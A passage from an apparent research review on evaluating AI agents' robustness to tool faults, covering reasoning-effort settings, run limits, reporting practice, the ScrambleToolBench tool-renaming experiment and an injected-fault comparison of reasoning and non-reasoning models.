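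Stress can itself change how much an agent reasons. If an agent reasons more after a tool fails, the extra reasoning is part of how it recovers. An evaluator who compares clean and stressed runs only when their token counts match will tend to discard the runs in which the fault was hard to recover from. It is safer to fix the effort setting, let the amount of reasoning vary, and report that amount.

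Comparing models at equal cost is useful to a buyer who wants to know which one completes more work for the money, but it makes the result depend on prices. Chen and colleagues spent $33 on 25 runs of DeepSeek V4, which produced 6.0 million output tokens, and $33 on 25 runs of GPT-6 Sol, which produced 0.7 million. DeepSeek's price fell by 43% within two days of the date they used for prices, so a comparison at equal cost would soon have been out of date.

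Giving agents equal wall-clock time shows which can meet a deadline, but it also favors those on fast servers, and server speed may vary with the provider and the hour. The median robotics session took 29 minutes with DeepSeek V4 and 3 minutes with GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek's longer reasoning and slower servers probably each explain part of that difference, and a time limit would count both against it.

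The remaining option is to run every model at its own maximum effort, as Ye and colleagues did for their headline scores. This estimates the upper limit of a model's ability. If a model fails at medium effort, we can't tell whether it would have succeeded with more, and that uncertainty can be dangerous in safety testing. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites a definition of evaluations as tests that give early warning when a model approaches a dangerous capability. A test at low effort could give that warning too late.

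Testing at maximum effort, however, shows little about how an agent will perform at the cheaper setting that a company will deploy. An airline that handles thousands of rebookings a day may well choose low or medium effort, and it needs to know how well the agent works at that setting when the booking system times out. Maximum effort also may not give the best score (Kimi K3 solved slightly fewer Terminal-Bench tasks at max than at low), and one developer's top level may involve far more reasoning than another's. For research on robustness, the objection about deployment seems stronger than the case for maximum effort, because broken tools mainly affect systems in use. Evaluators who can afford two levels should run both the maximum and the setting they expect people to deploy.

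### How step caps, token limits and timeouts distort the comparison

A limit that ends some runs early acts as a second experimental treatment, and it rarely affects high and low effort equally. A step cap can penalize either one. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort, so a tight cap would mostly stop the runs with reasoning off. On Liu and colleagues' drafting task, Opus 5 took 65 turns at low effort, 101 at xhigh and 121 at max. All three runs earned full marks, but a cap of 100 turns would have cut off the xhigh and max runs and could have made high effort look harmful.

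The same cap can also favour one model over another. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both passed all 13 tasks that involved writing a program from a specification, but Fable 5.1 averaged 20.8 turns and Opus 5 averaged 74.1. Stress makes caps tighter, because retries and detours use up steps. In StressWeb, even the graduate students needed about 50% more steps when actions failed at random. A cap that is high enough for every clean run may therefore cut off many runs under stress.

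Limits on output tokens mostly hurt high-effort runs. Hidden reasoning usually counts as output, so a turn can reach the limit while the model is still reasoning and end before the agent acts. Liu and colleagues saw single turns of GLM-5.3 flash reach a cap of 64,000 tokens. The model's earlier runs had no cap because the program that forwarded requests put the limit in a field that the provider accepted but ignored. Liu and colleagues corrected the error and repeated most of the runs.

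High effort also more quickly fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In Ye and colleagues' runs, going from low to high effort raised the peak context from 25,000 to 49,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and from 8,000 to 32,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the window is small, the harness has to drop or compress earlier steps, which may include the error message the agent needs.

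Timeouts penalize slower settings, which usually means high effort. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents between 5 and 20 minutes per task, then stops them and grades whatever they have produced. GPT 5.4 scored 50.4% at low effort, 52.6% at medium and 45.0% at high. The drop at high effort is consistent with slow runs timing out, but the benchmark has only 60 tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

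Some timeouts are easy to overlook. The harness in the software-revival study canceled a request after about six minutes without data, but GLM-5.3 flash sometimes took half an hour over a single turn, so its first runs ended without producing any code. Liu and colleagues fixed this by sending signals while the harness waited and by raising the timeout. Without that fix, the model would have appeared unable to do the tasks.

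An evaluator can test whether a time limit matters by changing it. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from real sessions between developers and agents, allows 600 seconds per task. Cutting the limit to 300 seconds would have lost 301 successes, while extending it to 900 would have added only 38, and the top four models kept their order. A study of reasoning effort should run this check separately at each effort level, since even a small number of added successes could come mostly from the highest level.

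### What evaluators and developers report

Several reports from 2026 state their limits clearly. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) lists the harness, time limit and any turn limit for each benchmark, such as 50 turns and one hour for Claw-Eval. Its time limit for WildClawBench is 24,000 seconds, at least 20 times what Ding and colleagues allow for any task in the original benchmark, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, gives similar details, including three hours per task on one benchmark and one hour with 200 turns on another. *WorkBorne* (2026) adds a thinking budget of 32,768 tokens, the context window size and the sampling settings. These details help, but as the robotics study showed, readers can't tell from a budget how much the model reasoned.

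Chen and colleagues report realized thinking tokens and the share of sessions logged at xhigh effort. Their records also show how easily researchers can lose track of the setting. The Claude agents took their effort level from the configuration of whichever computer ran the session, and the remote machines kept no record of it. On the local machine, most sessions with Fable 5.1 ran at medium, while most of the other logged sessions ran at xhigh.

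Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which observes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to the NIST draft, a protocol from the evaluation organisation METR, and the work of Rabanser and colleagues. El Filali and Bedar note that the EU's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" but offers little guidance on what these should contain. They argue that inference settings, including effort, are part of what an agent evaluation measures.

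### A reporting checklist and a minimal design

To let readers judge whether effort changed an agent's robustness, a study should report:

- the exact model version, the harness and the dates of the runs
- the effort label or thinking budget, with evidence from the requests that the provider received it
- realized reasoning tokens per turn and per run, separately for each effort level and for clean and stressed runs
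- tool calls, total tokens, time and cost, with the date of the prices
- every limit on steps, output, context and time, and the share of runs that each one ended at each level
- whether the harness or the model retries failed calls, and how many faults reached the agent
- the clean and stressed scores at each level, the number of runs per task and the spread between runs
- which runs the researchers excluded, and why

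Exclusions matter because long runs are more likely to hit a quota or lose a connection. Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of 215 runs for errors of this kind and reported the number. If such errors occur mostly at high effort, excluding the affected runs leaves a sample of shorter and perhaps easier ones.

Whether the harness or the model handles retries can determine whether reasoning effort affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original harness, a fixed program handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The original scoring also hid differences because it checked the form of the submission and not its content. When Zhang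 and colleagues let the models handle all three steps and compared the records with the correct ones, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. An effort comparison in the original harness would have found no effect, because the model made none of the decisions that more reasoning could have improved.

Their results also show that an average score can hide severe failures. GPT-4o ranked fifth of the eight models by average score but scored 0 in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787.

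The smallest adequate experiment has four conditions: low and high effort, each with clean and stressed runs. Every condition uses the same tasks and repeats each one several times. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) varies effort but not stress, running two agents at a series of effort levels. The higher levels clearly used more tokens (from 69,600 to 170,500 for the Codex agent), but performance appeared to improve on only some metrics. A robustness study would add stress as a second factor.

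The researcher can then fit one equation to all the runs. Let p be the probability of success, H equal 1 at high effort and 0 at low, and S equal 1 under stress and 0 without it:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bH + cS + d(H × S) + task effect

The task effect allows some tasks to be harder than others. Here b is the benefit of high effort in clean runs, b + d is its benefit under stress, both in log odds, and d is the interaction. If d is positive, stress lowers the odds of success by a smaller factor at high effort. For the invented agent described earlier, d would be slightly negative. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied statistical models of this general type to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that the statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression.

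A short pilot can reveal most of the problems described above. It should confirm that realized reasoning differs between the two levels, that clean scores leave room to rise and fall, and that the limits end few runs in any condition. In the main experiment, the researcher should interleave the conditions over time. Chen and colleagues ran their Opus 5 agent without a budget from 18 to 22 September and the two with budgets from 22 to 25 September, so any change the provider made that week could be mistaken for an effect of the setting. Faults should occur at fixed points in the task, such as the first attempt to book, so that agents that make more calls do not encounter more faults.

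Such an experiment need not be very expensive. Running 50 tasks five times each under four conditions takes 1,000 runs. If each run cost as much as Opus 5's on the accounting task, $1.00 at low effort and $4.79 at max, the total would be about $2,900. With success rates like those of the invented agent, the difference in differences would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points if all the runs were independent. The standard error would be smaller for an estimate that applies only to those 50 tasks, because every condition uses the same ones.

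## Tools that change their names: the ScrambleToolBench experiment

ScrambleToolBench, a benchmark released in August 2026, includes an experiment close to the four-condition design described above. Its designers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with and without a stress that changes which name calls which tool. Both models completed many more episodes under this stress at higher effort. It is less clear whether effort also reduced the damage the stress caused, and the designers' summary of what the extra reasoning did fits only part of their data.

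### Twenty-eight tools without descriptions

The agent works in a simulated computer system with 28 tools for ordinary administrative jobs, such as listing the files in a folder, decoding text or looking up an internet address. It sees only a code for each tool, such as fn_fc40, so it has to call the tools to learn what they do and which arguments they take. For the 19 tools that take arguments, a badly formed call returns an error that shows which arguments the tool needs, and a second call shows what the tool does.

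An episode consists of five tasks. In each task, the agent must use four tools and then submit an answer. In one task, for example, it finds an encrypted file, reads it, decodes the contents and decrypts them. The agent may take up to 100 actions per task, and can also skip a task or end the episode. It completes an episode only if it solves all five tasks.

With readable tool names, most of the 15 models in the experiment's main comparison needed 25 to 27 actions per episode, where the minimum is 25. They completed 93% of episodes on average. With scrambled names, the average fell to 32%, and several smaller models completed none. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every episode, although Gemini's action count rose from about 25 to 81.

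The designers combined effort with one stress, called drift. Four times in an episode, between tasks, drift selects seven of the 28 tool names and rearranges the tools behind them, so that each of the seven names now calls a tool that another of them used to call. All 28 tools keep working, so every task remains solvable, but the agent's knowledge is partly out of date. The agent discovers this when a familiar name returns an unfamiliar response. The labels on a tool's output are also meaningless codes, but they stay with the tool when its name changes, so an agent that remembers them can recognize which tool it has called.

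Agents sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a changed response. Qwen 3.6 27B had learned that fn_fc40 searched files. After a drift, the same name returned empty results. The model reasoned that the file might have a number in its name, and it was still calling the same tool with small variations several steps later.

### Effort and completion under drift

The table shows the share of 20 episodes that each model completed at low and high effort. The names are scrambled in every condition, including the clean runs, which have no drift.

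| Model and effort | Clean | With drift | Absolute drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 55% | 10% | 45 points | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists low as the bottom level for Gemini 3.1 Pro and describes the levels as relative allowances for thinking, not guaranteed amounts. High is the default for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5. Anthropic offers two higher levels for Sonnet 5, xhigh and max, which the experiment did not include.

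This evidence clearly favors high effort for a company whose tools might change their names. Under drift, Gemini completed 18 episodes at high effort and 2 at low effort, while Sonnet completed 20 at high effort and 12 at low effort. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

Drift lowered both models' scores less at high effort. The difference in differences is −35 points for Gemini (10 − 45) and −25 for Sonnet (0 − 25). If each condition had 20 independent episodes, the standard errors would be about 15 and 14 points. Even these are slightly too small, because the usual formula assigns no sampling error to a score of 100%. Gemini's interaction between drift and effort is therefore probably real when measured in points, while Sonnet's could be due to chance.

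Measured in odds, the interaction may not exist. At low effort, drift took Gemini from 11 successes and 9 failures to 2 successes and 18 failures, which divides its odds of success by 11. At high effort, it completed all 20 clean episodes, so its odds can't be computed. But if its true success rate was 99%, dividing its odds of 99 to 1 by 11 gives 9 to 1, or a 90% success rate, which is what Gemini achieved under drift. The assumption is reasonable, because an agent with a true rate of 99% would complete 20 episodes out of 20 about 82% of the time. The same calculation for Sonnet gives a 96% success rate under drift, and an agent with that rate would complete all 20 episodes nearly half the time. Drift may therefore have reduced the odds just as much at high effort, with little visible effect because success rates were so close to 100%. A harder version of the benchmark, on which the high-effort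 agents failed some clean episodes, could settle this.

The all-or-nothing score also makes Sonnet look more fragile at low effort than it was. Under drift, it completed 60% of episodes but solved an average of 4.50 of the five tasks, compared with 4.85 in clean runs. Gemini's loss at low effort was severe by either measure, and its average fell from 3.40 tasks to 1.25. At high effort, its average fell only from 5.00 to 4.90.

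### A ranking that depends on the setting

These results illustrate why comparing two models requires controlling effort. The table shows which model completed more episodes under drift for each pairing of settings.

| | Gemini at low (10%) | Gemini at high (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet at low (60%) | Sonnet ahead by 50 points | Gemini ahead by 30 points |
| Sonnet at high (100%) | Sonnet ahead by 90 points | Sonnet ahead by 10 points |

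Sonnet leads when both models run at low effort and when both run at high. But an evaluator who ran Gemini at high effort and Sonnet at low would conclude that Gemini was more robust, by both completion rate and retention (90% against 71%). With the settings reversed, Sonnet would appear to lead by 90 points.

With only 20 episodes per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. The 50-point lead at low effort is far larger than chance would produce, but the 10-point lead at high effort is a difference of only two episodes. The reversal, 18 episodes against 12, is borderline, since a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two agents were equally good.

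Sonnet's small lead at high effort also came with about 3.5 times as much output as Gemini's. Under drift, Sonnet generated 11,652 completion tokens (the text the model writes) per solved task, compared with 3,332 for Gemini.

Models in the same evaluation can run at different effort levels if the evaluator leaves the settings at their defaults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists the model's default effort as "none", and Google's guide lists "minimal" for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5 default to "high". In the 15-model comparison, GPT-5.4 completed no episodes under drift, and it quit early in every episode it failed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed none even without drift. The designers describe the action limits and random seed for that comparison but give no effort settings. If they used the defaults, two of the weakest results came from models doing little or no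 reasoning, and the table can't show how those models would compare with the leaders at equal settings.

### Cycle tracing, a cheap way to recover

An agent that has kept a record of the tools can find a renamed one without searching at random. The designers call this cycle tracing. In an invented example, drift has rearranged three tool names.

| Name | Tool before drift | Tool after drift |
|---|---|---|
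| A | Read a file | Decrypt text |
| B | List a folder | Read a file |
| C | Decrypt text | List a folder |

The agent needs to read a file, so it calls A, but the response comes from the decryption tool. The agent's record lists that tool as C, so it calls C next and gets the folder tool, which the record lists as B. It then calls B, which reads the file. The agent needed the last of these three calls anyway, so recovery took two extra calls.

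The method works because every moved tool has taken the old name of another moved tool. Each wrong response identifies a tool whose old name must now belong to something else, and calling those old names in turn eventually reaches the tool the agent wants. The agent can do this without knowing how many tools moved or that they form a cycle. Each call also corrects one entry in its record, so by the end it knows the new name of every tool in the cycle.

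In ScrambleToolBench, the seven moved names always form a single cycle, so a complete trace costs six extra calls. An agent that tried the other 27 names in random order would need 14 on average. Often no recovery is necessary, because none of the four tools that a task requires has moved. If the seven names are chosen at random, the probability of that is the chance that all four tools are among the 21 that stayed put:

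(21/28) × (20/27) × (19/26) × (18/25) ≈ 0.292

At least one needed tool has therefore moved in about 70.8% of tasks. Recovery takes six extra actions, even when two or three needed tools have moved, because a single trace finds them all. The expected number of extra actions per task is 0.708 × 6, or about 4.25.

The designers compared this figure with the agents' behaviour in tasks 2 to 5, which follow a drift. They subtracted the five actions that a task requires and divided the rest by 4.25. They excluded episodes in which the agent quit a task early, so there is no comparable figure for Gemini at low effort. The last column uses the same data to show the number of actions in drift runs minus the number in clean runs.

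| Model and effort | Actions per task, clean | Actions per task, drift | Multiple of 4.25 | Actions added by drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, low | 20.1 | 43.0 | 8.94 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5, medium | 17.1 | 36.3 | 7.38 | 19.3 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 16.4 | 36.9 | 7.52 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 9.8 | 28.7 | 5.57 | 18.8 |

Both models used far more actions than the efficient method, but the multiples exaggerate how badly they handled drift. Sonnet used 16 to 20 actions per task even without drift, mainly because it was still discovering tools. Learning all 28 takes about 47 calls, and neither model finished during the first task. At high effort, Gemini had successfully used about 21 of the tools by then and Sonnet about 22. An agent can't trace a chain through a tool it has never seen, and the six-call guarantee assumes a complete and current record. Counting only the actions that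 drift added, Sonnet used about 5.4, 4.5 and 4.8 times the expected number at low, medium and high effort, and Gemini used about 4.4 times at high, so the two models were about equally inefficient by this measure.

As another allowance for the agents, the designers recalculated the multiples without counting calls that failed for ordinary reasons, such as a missing file, once the agent knew which arguments the tool took. Sonnet's multiples fell to between 4.8 and 5.7 and Gemini's to 3.6, all still well above what tracing requires.

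A more direct test is whether an agent that has just found a moved tool calls the next name in the chain within its next three actions. Sonnet did so in 14.0% of 564 opportunities at low effort, 11.9% of 590 at medium and 14.1% of 604 at high. Choosing at random among the names it already knew would have given 10.6%. Gemini at high effort did so in 11.0% of opportunities, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Sonnet may have followed the chain slightly more often than chance at low and high effort, but there is no sign that extra reasoning helped it discover the method.

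Neither Sonnet nor Gemini discovered the method through practice. Each episode contains four drifts of the same form, so an agent could notice the pattern and become more efficient. At high effort, Sonnet's action count rose from 33 in the second task to 43 in the fifth. Gemini's fell from 30 to 24, but it followed the chain no more often than chance, so it must have saved those actions in some other way.

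### Two ways in which effort helped

If the agents did not find a cleverer way to recover, more effort must have helped them in some other way, and the failed episodes show that this differed between the models. At low effort, Gemini failed 9 clean episodes and 18 under drift, and in all 27 it ended the episode itself before reaching the limit of 100 actions. At high effort it failed two episodes in total, so nearly all of its improvement came from continuing where it would have quit at low effort.

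It is unclear whether better thinking caused this. Reasoning may have helped Gemini work out that a wrong response meant a tool had been renamed and that the task was still possible. Or the low setting may make the model finish sooner, as Anthropic's documentation describes for some of its own models. A version of the benchmark with no option to quit would help distinguish these explanations. If Gemini at low effort then completed most episodes, it had lacked persistence rather than understanding.

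Sonnet never quit at any effort level. All of its low-effort failures, three in clean runs and eight under drift, came from tasks that reached 100 actions. More effort made its search less repetitive. Over an episode with drift, it tried almost all of the 28 tools at every effort level, but its calls to names it had already explored fell from 164 at low effort to 134 at medium and 132 at high. In the later tasks, it also made fewer calls to names that the latest drift had not changed. Episodes with a timed-out task fell from eight at low effort to one at medium and none at high.

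Nearly all of Sonnet's improvement therefore came between low and medium effort. At high effort it used about as many actions as at medium and repeated itself about as often, which suggests that users could choose medium under this kind of stress and lose little.

Sonnet's result also depends on the action limit, because it kept searching until the limit stopped it. A limit of 200 actions might have let it complete some of the eight episodes it failed at low effort, which would have reduced the apparent interaction. A tighter limit could have made high-effort runs fail too. Gemini's low-effort failures do not depend on the limit in this way, because Gemini never reached it.

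### Whether effort only bought more search

According to the study's abstract, more reasoning "only amplifies this expensive brute-force search rather than enabling deductive recovery". The cycle-tracing figures support the claim about deduction. The claim about brute-force search is hard to reconcile with the study's data, because at higher effort Sonnet repeated fewer searches and both models completed more episodes.

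The token counts don't show search becoming less efficient at higher effort either. The designers divided all the completion tokens in a condition, including those from failed episodes, by the number of tasks solved. Gemini's tokens per solved task stayed almost constant across effort levels, at 1,580 to 1,686 in clean runs and 3,332 to 3,382 under drift. Under drift, Sonnet used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The increase from medium to high was about 20% and came with little gain in completion.

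In one sense, the claim is right for Gemini. At low effort under drift, it solved 1.25 tasks per episode, which implies about 4,200 completion tokens per episode. At high effort, it solved 4.90 and used about 16,300. Its completion tokens roughly quadrupled, but so did the number of tasks solved. Sonnet used nearly the same number of tokens per episode at both levels, roughly 60,000 at low effort and 58,000 at high.

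Sun and colleagues found that higher effort generally cost more, but they compared only tasks that a model solved at every effort level, which leaves out the cost of failed runs. Under drift, low-effort Sonnet sometimes spent 100 actions on a task without solving it, which raises its average token use. Whether low effort saves money therefore depends on how often it fails. Counting input tokens would probably make low effort look even worse for Sonnet, which took more actions at that setting.

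### Memory in place of more reasoning

Much of the agents' waste came from forgetting or misusing what they had already learned, which suggests giving them a better record instead of more reasoning. The designers built a version of the agent that keeps two sets of notes throughout each episode. One holds the steps that solved earlier tasks, and the other lists each tool name with what the agent believes the tool does, its arguments, and the agent's confidence. The harness puts both into the prompt before every action, and the agent can revise them whenever it acts.

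They tested the notes with four models. The table shows the notes' effect under drift and how many times per task each agent called a name that no longer led to the intended tool.

| Model | Episodes completed, without and with notes | Outdated calls per task, without and with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25% and 40% | 3.67 and 2.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% and 60% | 2.38 and 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% and 100% | 2.75 and 2.77 |
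| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% and 95% | 0.93 and 0.44 |

All four models completed more episodes with notes, 59 out of 80 in total, compared with 48 without them. Each model ran 20 episodes per condition, so no single model's gain is conclusive. The notes do not seem to have helped mainly by preventing outdated calls, since Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gain in completed episodes but made slightly more outdated calls with notes. The designers suggest that a stored record can sometimes keep an agent using an old name if the agent does not update the record properly.

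Under drift, the notes reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions per episode from 155 to 140 and its exact repetitions of earlier calls from 38 to 25. They did not lead it to trace cycles. Although the notes contained what it needed to look up where a tool used to be, it followed the chain in only 12.8% of opportunities, compared with 10.9% for random choice.

Notes and higher effort seem to help in similar ways here, because both mostly reduced repetition. But the experiment tested Gemini with notes only at high effort, where it had little room to improve, so it can't show whether notes could replace reasoning. The most useful additional test would be low effort with notes. If Gemini still quit most episodes despite having good notes, then notes would not be a substitute for reasoning.

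*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests the substitution directly on a much smaller task. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were asked to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally a message announced that the lock on some file had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The prompt kept the complete history of events, so the agent could always work out the current state. The researchers separately controlled whether the model reasoned before acting and whether it could see its notes from earlier steps.

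Notes helped models that were not reasoning. In a set of 400 saved decisions per model, they reduced commands that broke the rule from 5.25 to 1.50 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.00 for Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning without notes reduced them to 0.50 and 1.00. The equal result for Qwen3.5-9B overstates how well notes can replace reasoning, because the model also became more passive. With its full earlier reasoning in view but no new reasoning, it safely moved log files 24 times, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without notes.

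The notes increased errors when the state changed. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 10 cases when it could not see its notes and in 31 when it could. With notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had been switched earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly reasoned that the file was unlocked. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements and telling the model that each was a separate event reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

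A list of tool names is the same sort of note, and each drift makes about a quarter of it wrong. Mouseli and Moayedi's models are small and their task is simple, so their numbers may not carry over to Gemini or Claude. But the results suggest that notes save an agent from working out the same facts repeatedly, while reasoning at the time of action helps it notice when the facts have changed. The two can also work together, as in longer, 16-turn episodes, where Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking fell from 4.6% to 1.7% when it kept its earlier reasoning as well as reasoning afresh. If an agent's tools may change, each entry in its notes should at least record when the agent last confirmed it.

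### Several stresses at once

ScrambleToolBench has two other kinds of stress. In one, 15% of tool calls fail at random, and the agent should try again. In the other, calling certain tools gives the agent ten actions to finish the task. If it doesn't finish within that limit, the system resets and the agent has to collect the intermediate values again. The limit counts actions, not seconds, so it does not penalize long reasoning.

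Strong models coped fairly well with each stress separately but not with all three together. With all three, the average completion rate across the 15 models, without notes, fell to 3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of episodes with drift, 100% with random failures and 80% with windows. If the stresses had acted independently, it would have completed about 72% with all three (0.90 × 1.00 × 0.80), but it completed 20%. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 25%, compared with 50% by the same calculation. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 70% with windows alone and none with all three.

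The stresses are worse together because the right response to one can be wrong for another. An agent should call the same name again after a random failure but try a different one after a drift, and when both are possible, a single failed call may not show which has happened. Sonnet 5 immediately retried 72% of failed calls when random failures were the only stress and 84% under all three stresses, while its outdated calls per task rose from 2.33 under drift alone to 5.32 under all three. The window also limits search. Trying names at random takes 14 extra calls on average, more than the window allows, whereas cycle tracing takes at most six if the agent's record is current.

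Notes helped here too, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 50% of episodes with them. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved only from 25% to 30%. But Flash already solved 4.05 tasks per episode without notes, compared with 2.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it often failed an episode by a single task. Flash never quit an episode early under any scrambled condition, whereas early exits made up 37.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures.

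The designers varied effort only under drift, not under random failures, windows or the combination. Under drift, an agent can retry and search for up to 100 actions, and high effort already brings both models close to 100%. The combined condition leaves far more room for improvement. Less repetitive searching should also matter most there, because a ten-action window leaves little room for repeated calls. Running Sonnet 5 in that condition at low, high and xhigh would show whether extra reasoning can still help when the agent can't search for long.

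## Injected tool faults: reasoning models against their non-reasoning siblings

ScrambleToolBench scores whether an agent finishes its tasks. An agent may fail an episode because it never noticed a changed tool, or because it noticed but could not find the right one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) scores these steps separately and compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models commented on faults less often and changed course more often, but recovery rates did not clearly differ.

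The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services (a file system, a trading account, travel booking and others) run as ordinary programs, so a researcher can inspect their state after each run. Kraishan drew 24 tasks, with a median of five user requests each, and added a layer between the agent and the tools that injects one fault per trial:

- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
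- Missing tool: the agent calls a tool and learns that it is unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the tool rejects the call because of an unknown argument.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

The three pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model ran every task twice under each fault and twice without one. The Claude pair then repeated all its trials with an extra line in the prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the targeted tool.

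### Why noticing, replanning and recovery need separate scores

An agent that misses a fault might need better checks on tool results, while one that detects the fault but can't work around it might need better planning or another tool.

A language model scores noticing by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and labeling whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The model is not told whether there was a fault. Its labels matched Kraishan's own in 85.9% of 92 trials, which is good enough to compare groups but leaves many individual trials in doubt.

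Kraishan counts an agent as replanning if its next action uses a different tool or different arguments from the call that failed. The agent counts as recovered if every field of the final state matches the state the same model reached in a clean run of the same task. This avoids penalizing a weak model for tasks it could not do even without the fault. However, a model that fails a task in the same way with and without the fault also counts as recovered, so recovery here means that the fault left the end state unchanged.

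Two clean runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that figure, rather than 100%, is the baseline for judging recovery after a fault. Trials with timeouts matched a clean run 59.6% of the time, a difference of about 4 points, which is within the range of chance.

### Explicit and silent faults

| Condition | Noticed | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
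| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of silent faults were probably reports unrelated to the fault. If agents made unrelated reports equally often in both conditions, they caught about 44% of the corrupted values they would otherwise have accepted, or (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

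The three explicit faults require different responses, but agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content a tool returns. The comparison of timeouts with silent corruption supports this best, because both typically occurred at the second step.

Silent corruption hardly changed the final state, but it can still do harm. The fault alters only the value the agent sees, so an agent can report a wrong account balance to the user while leaving the account itself correct. Kraishan's recovery score would count that as a success.

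A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Part of that drop may come from tasks that had become impossible. Kraishan writes that calls after the fault behave normally, but also that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. If the tool stayed unavailable and no other tool did the same job, some agents could not have reached the clean end state however well they reasoned.

Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they did not, but this comparison pools all fault types, and silent corruption is both hard to notice and unlikely to change the end state. Within the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, that ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance.

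### The paired comparison

Kraishan matched each reasoning model's trial with its sibling's trial on the same task, fault and repetition, which gave 450 pairs.

| Outcome and family | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed, Claude | 82.0% | 88.2% | −6.2 (−11.4 to −1.2) |
| Noticed, DeepSeek | 78.6% | 82.5% | −4.0 (−14.8 to +5.0) |
| Noticed, Qwen | 67.5% | 84.0% | −16.6 (−27.2 to −6.2) |
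| Replanned, Claude | 75.2% | 70.8% | +4.3 (−2.3 to +11.8) |
| Replanned, DeepSeek | 74.6% | 65.9% | +8.7 (−5.5 to +23.8) |
| Replanned, Qwen | 92.6% | 74.8% | +17.8 (+11.3 to +24.2) |
| Recovered, Claude | 66.5% | 68.3% | −1.9 (−9.0 to +4.9) |
| Recovered, DeepSeek | 38.9% | 42.1% | −3.2 (−14.6 to +8.6) |
| Recovered, Qwen | 44.2% | 46.6% | −2.5 (−15.3 to +10.1) |

Across all pairs, the reasoning models noticed the injected faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning siblings and replanned 10.4 points more often. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The reasoning models also recovered 2.4 points less often, but the interval runs from −9.3 to +4.5, which includes zero.

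Much of the pattern comes from Qwen, whose reasoning version differs clearly from its sibling in both noticing faults and replanning. Neither DeepSeek difference is statistically reliable. Claude's difference in noticing faults holds in the matched pairs but not when Kraishan analyses all of Claude's fault trials together.

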